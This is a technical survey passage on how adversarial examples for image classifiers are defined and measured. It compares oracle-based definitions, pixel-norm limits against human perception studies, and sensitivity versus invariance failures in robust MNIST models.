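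Here g₂ turns an input into the features the oracle relies on, d₂ is a distance between those features, and δ₂ is a small limit. Someone reading a handwritten 0, for instance, ignores the background pixels, so changes there should add little or nothing to the distance. The oracle thus supplies the labels and also determines which changes count as small.

On the line, with ordinary distance for d₂, the move from 0.25 to 0.15 qualifies, but the other two moves do not because they change the correct label. Taken literally, the formula also admits the reverse move, from 0.15 to 0.25, in which the classifier goes from wrong to right. Wang and colleagues clearly mean to start from inputs that the model classifies correctly, but the three conditions do not require this.

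Wang and colleagues point out that other researchers could leave out the condition f₂(x) = f₂(x′) only by assuming that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, meaning that two inputs close enough by the oracle's measure share a label with probability 1. They also anticipate the objection that if anyone could write down the oracle, there would be no need to train a classifier. For malware they have a good reply, since a virtual machine can serve as the oracle but is slow to run. For images they cite neuroscience on the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that process visual input in stages. This research makes it plausible that people have something like g₂ but does not provide a formula for it.

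Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a closely related kind of distance, one aligned with the oracle, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, by choosing the class of the nearest example. Wang and colleagues require only that inputs within δ₂ of each other share a label, so the proof does not show that their distance is as hard to build. But anyone who had it could still label many new inputs by copying the label of a known input within δ₂.

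### An oracle that can decline to answer

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. An oracle that had to call each one a panda or a wombat would give meaningless answers, and several definitions let it decline. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, use a ground-truth function g with the values 1, −1 and 0, where 0 means that the input is not relevant. The classifier h can answer only 1 or −1. An input x′ within the permitted distance of x is an adversarial example if

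g(x) · g(x′) > 0, h(x) = g(x), and h(x′) ≠ g(x′).

The product is positive only if both inputs belong to the same class and neither is irrelevant. In their example, a photograph of a panda has the label 1 and a picture of pure noise has the label 0. The panda with a little noise added isn't strictly a photograph of anything, but it still has the label 1, "as a human would classify it as a panda". Under this definition, a classifier that labels pure noise as a panda has made no adversarial error, however high its confidence.

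Tramèr and colleagues use an oracle that returns either a class or, for inputs that people would not label, the symbol ⊥. Their initial definition is as broad as Goodfellow's but uses the oracle as the standard. Read literally, it would make all static adversarial for any classifier that never answers ⊥, because the oracle returns ⊥ on static. Their stated goal is narrower and requires agreement only on inputs to which the oracle assigns a class. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, also allow an empty label, but they separate labelling from detection, using one function to supply the true labels and a "human-like distinguisher" whose task is to tell attacks from ordinary inputs. They concede that human-like perception has no well-established mathematical framework, and they treat existing norms and similarity measures as approximations of that perception.

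A person can be sure that static shows no digit, which is different from knowing that a figure halfway between a 4 and a 9 is a digit but not knowing which one. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, Ma and Ying (2020) build their account on the second case, uncertainty about which class an input belongs to. They call the oracle a teacher and the classifier a student. In a task with two classes, the teacher labels each input A, B or U for "uncertain", and a student is strongly robust if it agrees with the teacher on every input labeled A or B, regardless of what it does on inputs labeled U.

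This option can determine whether an attack counts. Suppose the oracle on the line is uncertain between −0.1 and 0.1. The move from −0.05 to 0.05 now stays inside the uncertain zone, so it no longer produces an error. The move from 0.25 to −0.05 ends in that zone, so the classifier's new answer is neither right nor wrong. Only the move from 0.25 to 0.15 still produces a definite error.

### Robustness relative to a teacher

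Ma and Ying conclude more generally that a classifier can be robust only with respect to a particular teacher. In one of their examples, each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The teacher uses only the first number and assigns the label A if it is at least 0.5, B if it is at most −0.5, and U otherwise. In each training input, both numbers are at least 0.5 or both are at most −0.5. A student that places its boundary as far as possible from the training data will divide the plane along the line where the two numbers add up to 0.

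The student labels every training example correctly, and no L2 change smaller than about 0.7 makes it err on any of them, so it is very robust by the usual measure. But it gets the pair (0.6, −0.9) wrong. The teacher answers A because 0.6 is above 0.5, while the student answers B because the sum is negative. The student uses the second number, which the teacher ignores. If the teacher instead answered A when the sum is at least 0.5 and B when it is at most −0.5, the same student would make no errors.

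The teacher is usually human, but Ma and Ying also allow a physical process or another neural network. They give the example of a network that answers A when its confidence is above 99%, B when it is below 1%, and U in between.

Ma and Ying trace adversarial examples to the student's lack of information about how the teacher decides. In their example, the two numbers always go together in the training data, so the student can't tell which one matters. The student can ask the teacher to label more inputs, which they prove is too slow in some cases, or the teacher can volunteer how it decides. On this view, making a network robust in the usual sense partly means teaching it which differences people ignore.

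They also define a weaker, more practical form of robustness, which considers only the inputs that a given attack can produce and that the teacher can label with certainty. The student has to match the teacher's label for the altered input. This is an error-region definition that excludes uncertain cases, and it does not penalise a student for changing its label when the class has really changed.

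### Problems with a human oracle

These definitions treat the oracle as a function that returns the right answer for any input. People fall short of this in several ways, starting with the inputs they have to label. Petersen and Zech consider a classifier that agrees with the ground truth on every input the data source can produce. It has no adversarial examples if all other inputs are irrelevant, but it can have them if people still recognise a class in some of those inputs, such as a panda with added noise. All of its errors are then on inputs the data source could never produce, and the only evidence that they are errors is that people would have answered differently.

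People also disagree about labels, as the individual differences over digit-like images showed. Wang and colleagues assume a noiseless oracle and leave noisy ones to future work. Petersen and Zech let the label of a given input vary, and define the ground truth as the more probable label. This rule is reasonable, but it discards the degree of agreement. A perturbation that reduces the share of people who say "3" from 99% to 51% leaves the correct label unchanged, while one that reduces it from 51% to 49%, with the rest saying "5", changes the correct label even though very few people changed their answer.

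Tramèr and colleagues used a stricter standard to test whether altered digits had changed class. They counted a change only if more than 70% of a panel of people agreed on the same new label. An altered 3 that 60% call a 5 and 40% still call a 3 therefore counts as a failed attempt. A higher threshold makes the counted changes more convincing but reduces their number. Similarly, Diochnos and colleagues think the pictures that Elsayed and colleagues briefly showed people are confusing enough that "I do not know" would be a plausible answer.

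Choosing who decides the correct label is one way to reduce disagreement. Borji, in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, proposes that human experts or accurate physical measurements should determine it, "but not the average person". Borji's preferred definition requires that the change preserve this label and that the classifier give a different one. Ordinary people can then be wrong, and whether the classifier agrees with them is irrelevant, but the circularity remains for the experts.

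How much expert labels help depends on the task. An ornithologist can correct a layperson about a species of bird, and a biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong. For most perturbed photographs of everyday objects, though, experts have only the same pixels as everyone else. Borji also expects a model that robustly predicts the experts' labels to naturally behave much like people. That seems likely for cats and bananas, but less so for tasks in which experts and laypeople regularly disagree.

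The most common problem is that nobody collects the labels. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" for this reason and adopt the corrupted-instance definition. The expense that Goodfellow mentioned recurs with every model, because an attack produces different pictures for each. Collecting five answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would require 50,000 human judgements for every new model. Tramèr and colleagues kept the cost down by making a single set of altered digits and testing all their models on it.

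To find the worst case under the error-region definition, an attacker would have to keep asking people for the correct label during the search, not just for the finished pictures, because the label might change as the attacker alters the picture. The corrupted-instance definition keeps the label fixed, so the attacker can compute at each step which change best pushes the classifier away from it.

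As a result, papers sometimes define adversarial examples one way and score models another. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) require that an adversarial perturbation leave the true label unchanged and that the classifier misclassify the altered input. They note that the true labelling function has no adversarial perturbations under this definition. But they measure robust accuracy with the standard formula, which compares the classifier's answer for every input within the perturbation budget with the original input's label. They acknowledge that this score measures stability rather than correctness.

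### Measuring without an oracle

Prediction change avoids all these problems, since it involves no correct labels. But Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out that a network can be robust under this definition by always making the same incorrect prediction. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its prediction, but it is right only about a tenth of the time. Prediction change therefore needs to be reported together with accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires the oracle, at least for the original inputs.

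Requiring the classifier to be right about the original leaves another ambiguity. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ask what to do when the original is misclassified but a close neighbour is classified correctly. Perhaps the original is then an adversarial example for the neighbour. On the line, 0.15 is an adversarial example for 0.25. If the dataset contains 0.15 instead of 0.25, the pair has no adversarial example under the standard definition, because the classifier is already wrong about the original. Only the choice of starting point differs between the two cases.

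Mu and Lim keep the standard definition despite this, but they say researchers have never agreed on which quantity represents robustness. They compare six, including the share of inputs with no adversarial example within the budget, the share on which a particular attack fails, and versions that tolerate a small proportion of misclassified neighbours. These differ in how many neighbours have to pass and in how one checks them. All six use the original's label as the correct label for every neighbour, so none of them handles cases where the correct label changes.

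Henderson and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to work without an oracle, mainly for text, where the correct output is often unknown or ambiguous. They took an idea from control theory, in which engineers call a system stable if a small change in its input causes only a proportionally small change in its output. Their measure, adversarial gain, is the ratio of the two:

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′).

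D_out and D_in are the distances between outputs and between inputs, which are first converted into suitable features if necessary. The measure does not assume that the output should stay the same, so an attacker may change the input a lot as long as the output changes disproportionately. The measure also applies to people. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the photograph of a dress whose colours people famously disagreed about might be a high-gain input for human vision.

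Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that high gain alone does not show that the model made a mistake, so they compare it with the gain between randomly chosen pairs of real inputs. For a classifier of film reviews, with D_in as the number of words changed and D_out as 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise, real pairs had an average gain of 0.018 and attacked pairs 0.241. But suppose someone inserts "not" into a review and the classifier correctly changes its answer. One changed word and one changed label give a gain of 1, more than fifty times the average for real pairs, so by this measure the correct answer looks far more suspicious than a typical attack.

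A distance based on meaning could fix this if it placed the two reviews far apart. Henderson and colleagues tried one using InferSent, a program that converts sentences into vectors. It worked well for the review with "cram" and "cheesy", where the gain of 1.34 was close to that of real pairs, consistent with their suspicion that the meaning had changed. In another review, the attack added the words "fiorentino brio", but the InferSent distance was zero, so the gain was infinite. In a news summary, the input distance rounded to zero and the gain was about 4,694, a figure that depends heavily on the tiny constant they added to avoid dividing by zero.

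Using gain thus replaces the problem of defining correct labels with the problem of choosing a distance. On the line, with ordinary distance, the faulty classifier has a gain of 10 when it wrongly changes its answer between 0.25 and 0.15, the same gain a perfect classifier has when it correctly changes its answer between 0.05 and −0.05. To distinguish a mistake from a justified change of answer, D_in has to reflect which changes matter for the task, and for most language and image tasks, people again decide that.

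## Norm limits compared with what people can see

Most image researchers measure the change to a picture with an Lp norm and assume that a small enough limit keeps the change invisible. But any Lp norm depends only on the size of the pixel changes, not on where they are or whether they raise or lower the values. Noise on a clear sky therefore has the same norm as identical noise on gravel, although a viewer will notice it much more easily on the sky.

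### What makes a change visible

People notice changes less easily in busy parts of a picture than in smooth ones, an effect vision researchers call texture masking. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this by changing a 3 by 3 block of pixels by 100 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, more than twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The block is easy to see in a smooth area but hard to make out in a textured one. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) reproduces a similar comparison from earlier work, in which identical noise is more noticeable on sky than on rocks.

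Visibility also depends on spatial frequency, which is how finely a pattern alternates between light and dark. People are less sensitive to very fine patterns than to coarser ones, and JPEG compression relies on this when it discards fine detail. Suppose an attacker covers a grey picture with stripes that are alternately 4 steps lighter and 4 steps darker. Stripes eight pixels wide and stripes one pixel wide have the same size under every Lp norm, but the wide ones are much easier to see at normal reading distance.

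A pattern's visibility depends on how fine it is when it reaches the eye, and therefore on viewing distance. On a screen with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, one-pixel stripes go through about 17 light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field at half a metre. At two metres they go through about 70, which is too fine for even sharp-sighted people to resolve, so the stripes blend into a uniform grey. Enlarging the picture makes the pattern coarser. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so people usually look at it enlarged, with each pixel visible as a square.

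Colour also matters, because people are most sensitive to changes in green, then red, then blue. Liu and colleagues quote the weights that software commonly uses to convert colour to greyscale, which are 0.587 for green, 0.299 for red and 0.114 for blue. By these weights, a change in green alters the brightness about five times as much as the same change in blue. Ho and Wookey add that people are more sensitive to changes in brightness than to changes in hue. They tried to use this by raising one colour channel while lowering another, so that the brightness stayed roughly constant, but the resulting coloured speckle was more visible than ordinary attack noise. They judged this by eye and did not measure it, but it suggests that these factors do not combine in a simple way.

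### A threshold that depends on brightness

Researchers in image processing have formulas for the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that a viewer can detect. Liu and colleagues use one that depends on the brightness of the background:

JND(I) = 17 · (1 − √(I/127)) + 3 if I ≤ 127,

JND(I) = (3/128) · (I − 127) + 3 if I > 127.

Here I is the highest brightness among a pixel and its eight neighbours, on the 0 to 255 scale. On black, I is 0 and the visibility threshold is 17 + 3 = 20 steps. On mid-grey, I is 127, so the first term is zero and the threshold is 3. On white, I is 255 and the threshold is 3 + 3 = 6. A change of 8 steps is therefore well below the threshold on black, but more than twice the threshold on mid-grey and slightly above it on white.

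The same formula shows where each of the common perturbation limits becomes visible:

| Change in steps | Background levels where the change exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 4 | 113 to 169 |
| 8 | 64 and above |
| 16 | 8 and above |
| 32 | All |

By this measure, only limits below 3/255 keep a perturbation invisible on every background. But the formula is a rough guide, because it has no term for texture, viewing distance or the number of altered pixels. A change of 8 could be invisible on bright gravel, and a much larger change could go unnoticed if it affected only one pixel.

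### Large but hidden, small but visible

A slight movement of the whole picture can be very large in norm and still hard to see. Suppose a 224 by 224 picture shows a white square, 100 pixels wide, on a black background, and the square shifts one pixel to the right. One column of 100 pixels turns black and another turns white. With three colour values per pixel, 600 values change by the full range, so the L2 size is √600, or about 24.5. That is about twice the largest L2 size possible within an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The L-infinity size is 1, about 32 times the limit. Someone who saw the two pictures a minute apart would have little chance of noticing the difference, though someone who flicked between them on the same screen would probably see the square jump. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* makes the same point about slight rotations and shifts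 of photographs.

In another photograph of the same dimensions, a plain sky with a brightness of about 200 might fill a quarter of the picture. Noise that moves every value in the sky up or down by 8 steps stays within the L-infinity limit, and its L2 size is about 6.1, a quarter of the size of the shift. But the JND formula gives a threshold of 4.7 steps at this brightness, so the noise should be visible. A tighter limit would exclude this noise, but also much larger changes that nobody could see in the darker or busier parts of the photograph.

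### Asking people what they notice

Earlier work had shown that two pictures can look alike without being close in norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) showed that closeness in norm does not guarantee similarity either. In tests with small pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, people sometimes put two altered versions of a picture in different categories even though both were equally far from the original in L0, L2 or L-infinity.

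Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, objected that this test is too coarse, because people notice a change in a normal-sized photograph well before they would give it a different label. They also surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks with pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

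In their own experiment, Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, and submitted the picture when they first noticed a difference. They could step back to see the original again. Each photograph had ten kinds of perturbation, which ranged from changing a single red value to changing every value. Two came from standard attacks. Of 68 online participants, Sen and colleagues kept the 42 who reacted promptly to a sudden burst of noise in all four check trials.

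If people judged changes by a particular norm, every just-noticeable change to a given photograph would have the same size under that norm. The medians were far apart, as these comparisons on the 0 to 255 scale show (L1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs):

| Norm and photograph | Less visible for its size | More visible for its size |
|---|---|---|
| L1, panda | Fast gradient sign noise: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
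| L2, macaw | Every value moved towards the middle of the scale: 4,402 | PGD noise: 1,049 |
| L-infinity, cat | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 |

Spread over the 268,203 values in each photograph, the macaw figures come to about 8.5 steps per value for the first perturbation, which mostly lowers the contrast, and only 2 for the PGD noise. The L1 figure for the panda is about 4 steps per value. So the typical participant noticed noise from a standard attack at half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, although they could return to the original picture with a few key presses.

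A different choice of p would not solve the problem. Changing 288 values by the same amount a gives a perturbation of size a · 288^(1/p), wherever those values are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or concentrated around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps and those around the eyes at 37. No Lp norm can account for this difference. In the panda photograph, the median participant noticed a change to a central square at 6 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. At the same number of steps, the change to the whole picture is larger under any Lp norm with a finite p, so people should have noticed it sooner if the norm matched perception. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

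These comparisons were all within a single photograph, so giving each photograph its own limit would not help. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) describes a further problem that arises between photographs. A perturbation has the same norm whichever picture it is added to, but whether people can see it depends on the picture.

Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the L3 norm came closest to people's judgements, though it still varied considerably. Three alternatives to pixel norms, including one based on a neural network's internal features, did no better. The study used only three photographs, so this is weak evidence for using L3 in general. The evidence against an exact match between norms and perception is much stronger, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to rule one out. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image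 Classification* (2019) collected people's ratings of how closely adversarial images resembled the originals, and also found that Lp norms did not correlate with human judgement.

### Recent detection studies

Newer studies test the limits that researchers use. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 bird pictures, one at a time: ten photographs, each in its original form and altered at L-infinity limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Beforehand, participants saw examples of a clean picture, an obviously altered one and a barely altered one. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but flagged more than half of the altered pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that changes at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count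 as truly successful attacks.

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tests perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's likeness from photographs of their face, while leaving the photographs looking normal. Twenty-six volunteers saw each altered photograph beside its original and said which one was altered, or that the two were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each limit, giving 780 answers per limit. The volunteers answered correctly 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

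The third study is the 2026 sorting test from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. The results of the three studies are hard to reconcile at first sight:

| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Flag single pictures, four-fifths of them altered | More than half | Over 80% | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Pick the altered picture from a pair, or answer "same" | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
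| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Flag single pictures, half of them altered | Not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

The comparisons available to viewers are probably part of the explanation. In the face study, the clean original was always next to the altered version. In the bird survey, participants saw five versions of every photograph, so they could compare them from memory. They also had reason to be suspicious, because four-fifths of the pictures were altered and the instructions included an example of a hard-to-see perturbation. The pictures differ too, and texture masking should make noise harder to see on feathers than on smooth skin or a blurred background.

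The second test in the 2026 paper showed that attacks held to the same limit can differ in how visible they are. People picked out the most visible attack 84% of the time and the runner-up 54% of the time, although the most visible attack had a slightly smaller average L2 size (0.057 against 0.061). Switching from L-infinity to L2 would therefore not have predicted the ranking.

Some benchmarks still use limits at which people often notice the change. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents 216,000 altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. It describes adversarial changes as often imperceptible, but uses limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Elsayed and colleagues chose 32/255 knowing that their subjects would notice the change, and this limit exceeds the JND threshold on every background.

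### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, the share of altered pictures that people flag, does not by itself show how well they can see the changes, because someone who flags every picture has a hit rate of 100%. It must be compared with the false-alarm rate, the share of clean pictures that people flag by mistake. In the 2026 study, the false-alarm rate was 2% in the test at 16/255 and 6.9% in the test at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka plotted both rates, but their discussion relies on the hit rates.

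Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean. The assumption is that every picture gives the viewer some impression of having been altered, and that the strength of this impression varies randomly. Altered pictures give a stronger impression on average, and d′ is the size of that difference. The viewer flags any picture whose impression exceeds a cut-off. A cautious viewer sets the cut-off high, which lowers both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

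For the 2026 study, this gives a d′ of about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255, though these values are rough because the rates are averages over groups of viewers. Under the usual assumption that the impressions vary equally for clean and altered pictures, viewers with a neutral cut-off would have classified about 82% of pictures correctly at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255. The paper takes its 42% hit rate to mean that 58% of the altered pictures pass a human check. But the viewers hardly ever flagged a clean picture, so many of those 58% probably passed because the viewers were cautious, not because the changes were invisible.

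The same calculation shows how a hit rate of 80% at 8/255 could be compatible with one of 27.4%. Viewers with a d′ of 0.88 would reach 80% if they also flagged about 48% of the clean pictures. The participants in the bird survey may not have done so, but the difference between the two hit rates could come from sensitivity, caution or both.

The face study has a related problem. Xu and colleagues treat 35% correct at 4/255 as chance, since there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "same" was always wrong. People who saw no difference and said so would score 0%. Those who guessed evenly among the three answers would score 33%, and those who guessed only between the two pictures would score 50%. So 35% could mean that nobody saw anything, or that people saw the change in about a third of the pairs and answered "same" for the rest. Removing the "same"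 answer would fix chance at 50%, and researchers could then define the detection threshold as the size of change at which people are right, say, 75% of the time. That threshold would still apply only to the pictures, attack and viewing conditions in the test.

### What a small norm limit can still show

Goodfellow defended norms in 2018 on the practical grounds that they are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. There is also a logical defence, which does not require a norm to match human perception. If a model should withstand every change people cannot see, and every change within some small limit is invisible, then the model must withstand every change within that limit. Robustness within the limit is therefore necessary, though not sufficient. A model that stays correct on 60% of pictures under every change within the limit can stay correct on at most 60% under all invisible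 changes, because these include the changes within the limit. Göpfert and colleagues make a similar argument when they call robustness under a norm a reasonable lower bound. In terms of error rates, the errors an attack finds within the limit are the minimum that could be found among all invisible changes.

This works only if the limit is small enough. The JND formula suggests 2/255, and participants in the bird survey almost always missed changes at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka trained an ordinary network to recognise bird species, and its accuracy fell from 73.7% on clean pictures to 0.15% under attack at 1/255, a failure that can't be excused by saying people would have noticed the changes.

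The argument is less conclusive for defended networks. An adversarially trained network in the same study was 34.6% accurate on clean pictures, 22.2% at 2/255 and 4.6% at 8/255. More than half of the drop came above 2/255, where people increasingly notice the change, so the score at 8/255 doesn't show how the network would do against invisible changes alone. That score is still informative if the standard is that people would give the same label, but then the limit has to exclude changes that alter the label, whether or not people can see them.

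Göpfert and colleagues propose reporting a model's error rate as a curve over all values of ε instead of at a single limit. Readers could then look up the result at whatever perturbation size they consider invisible. The curve still depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, but for other classifiers it can change the curve's shape.

Good performance within a norm limit also does not protect a model against invisible changes outside it. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. Raising the limit to cover these changes would not work, because the one-pixel shift of the white square has an L-infinity size of 1, and a limit of 1 would let an attacker replace the picture with any other.

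## Permitted perturbations that change what people see

Even a perturbation limit far below 1 can let an attacker turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Robust accuracy doesn't account for this, because it always uses the original label. If a permitted change turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, "3" still counts as correct and "5" as wrong, even though people now see a 5.

### Sensitivity and invariance

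Tramèr and colleagues give a definition for each kind of failure. Both start from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly. O is the oracle, and ⊥ again means that it declines to label an input. An altered input x* within distance ε of x is

- a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

The definition of sensitivity assumes truth proximity up to ε instead of checking the correct label of x*. Invariance adversarial examples exist only beyond ε if this assumption holds. If it fails, some outputs counted as errors in a sensitivity test are correct.

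The definition of invariance needs the distance limit for a different reason. Without it, an attacker could claim to have altered an 8 by presenting any ordinary digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that is very robust in the usual sense but still easy to fool. It first makes every pixel with a value above 0.5 fully white and every other pixel fully black. Nearly all MNIST pixels start close to 0 or 1, so this step removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But an attacker can raise some black background pixels to 0.49, drawing grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4. People see the strokes, but the first step erases them, so the rest of the classifier receives exactly the same input as before.

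A test for one kind of failure can miss the other. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each point has 500 coordinates, but the classifier ignores ten of them when it estimates the point's distance from the centre, so it can underestimate the distance but not overestimate it. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until the classifier places it on the inner one, which is a sensitivity failure. This cannot happen to a point that starts on the inner sphere, but the attacker can change the ignored coordinates to move that point to the outer sphere, and the classifier will still place it on the inner one. A test for changed answers would therefore detect no failure on the inner sphere.

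### Why no single radius works

For an input x with correct label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

Setting the budget just below this value would also exclude some harmless changes, because a harmless change can be as large in Lp norm as one that changes the class. In one of their ImageNet examples, a change with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

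In Goodfellow's MNIST comparison, the closest 4 and 9 were 2.83 apart in L2, while noise of size 4.8 left a 4 readable. Suppose both figures apply to the same 4. A model that is robust up to 2.5 may still misread the noisy 4. Robustness up to 5 would prevent that, but it would also force the model to call the 9 a 4. No limit works, because it would have to be at least 4.8 to cover the noise and below 2.83 to exclude the 9. A distance that matched the oracle would avoid this problem, but constructing one is as hard as the classification task.

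ε*(x) can be much smaller than 0.76, the L-infinity distance between the nearest pair in Goodfellow's figures. That distance seemed to favour L-infinity because it was well beyond the noise, but it separates two digits already in the dataset. An attacker only has to change a digit enough for people to read it as a 9, which can take a much smaller change than turning it into an existing 9.

The size of the perturbation needed to change what people see varies from picture to picture. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and concluded that it may be difficult to set a consistent radius for the whole dataset. In photographs, a small L2 change is enough to cover up a small object.

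### Redrawing digits within the limit

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, which they considered the only vision dataset on which models could withstand sizeable perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a digit of another class that closely resembled it, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. In the L-infinity version, the program then moved each pixel's value as far towards that digit's as the limit allowed. In the L0 version, it copied only the clusters of pixels that seemed to matter, and the successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

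Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All of the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 clean digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so ordinary disagreement about handwriting cannot explain the results for the altered ones:

| Limit | New label, automated attack | New label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | Not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
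| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The figures for hand-made digits show that the program failed to find many possible class changes. With perturbations of up to 0.4, a person who knew which strokes to add or erase could change the class of almost any digit.

The automated figures may be slightly too high, since some of them don't seem to follow the 70% agreement rule. For the L0 attack, the 2020 paper reports 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107. The 2019 version gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the L-infinity attack at 0.3. The higher numbers probably include digits for which the new label was the most common answer but fell short of 70% agreement. Either way, a limit of 0.3, which researchers had treated as safe for MNIST, is large enough to change some digits into others.

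### Robust models that keep the old label

The developers of one model in the study had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make the model mislabel the digit. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, the model kept the original label 96% of the time. Its labels matched people's on only 60% of these images (63% in the paper's results section) and on 12% of the hand-made images.

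A model that always repeated the original label would have done about as well. People relabeled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so it would agree with them on at most 63% and 12%, respectively. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for digits that people now read differently.

Other models showed a similar pattern on the digits whose label had changed. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on those digits, alongside its ordinary robust accuracy, which uses the original labels. Binary-ABS is a defence that makes each pixel black or white before classifying the image, and the PGD model was adversarially trained at 0.3.

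| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD | 92% | 0% | 16% |

The undefended model's advantage at 0.3 is uncertain, because the agreement column for that limit rests on about 21 digits and the 2019 version reports 0% for its undefended network as well. A second experiment, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network at limits from 0 to 0.4, gives better evidence. The network agreed with people less as the limit rose, and even training at limits below 0.1 made it agree less than an undefended network did. Training at a limit of 0.2 gave little protection against an ordinary attack at 0.3, with only 6% of digits classified correctly, yet the trained network already overlooked more meaningful changes of that size than the undefended one did.

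A model can have this fault and still do very well on standard tests. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an artificial task. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. The second is +1 or −1, and in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is nearly always right, and an attacker who can move each number by up to 0.99 cannot change its output. But the attacker can change the correct label by flipping the sign of the first number. Robust accuracy is close to 100%, although the attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input.

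MNIST seems to contain clues of this kind. The number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and survives changes of 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, though they still agreed less than an undefended model when the perturbation limit was large.

### Altered photographs at the usual limit

A limit of 0.3 or 0.4 is about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought the same trade-off would affect photographs but was not yet apparent because no model was robust enough. They cited evidence at limits somewhat above 8/255. An ImageNet cat came to look like a shower curtain at 16/255, and CIFAR-10 pictures reliably fooled people at 25/255.

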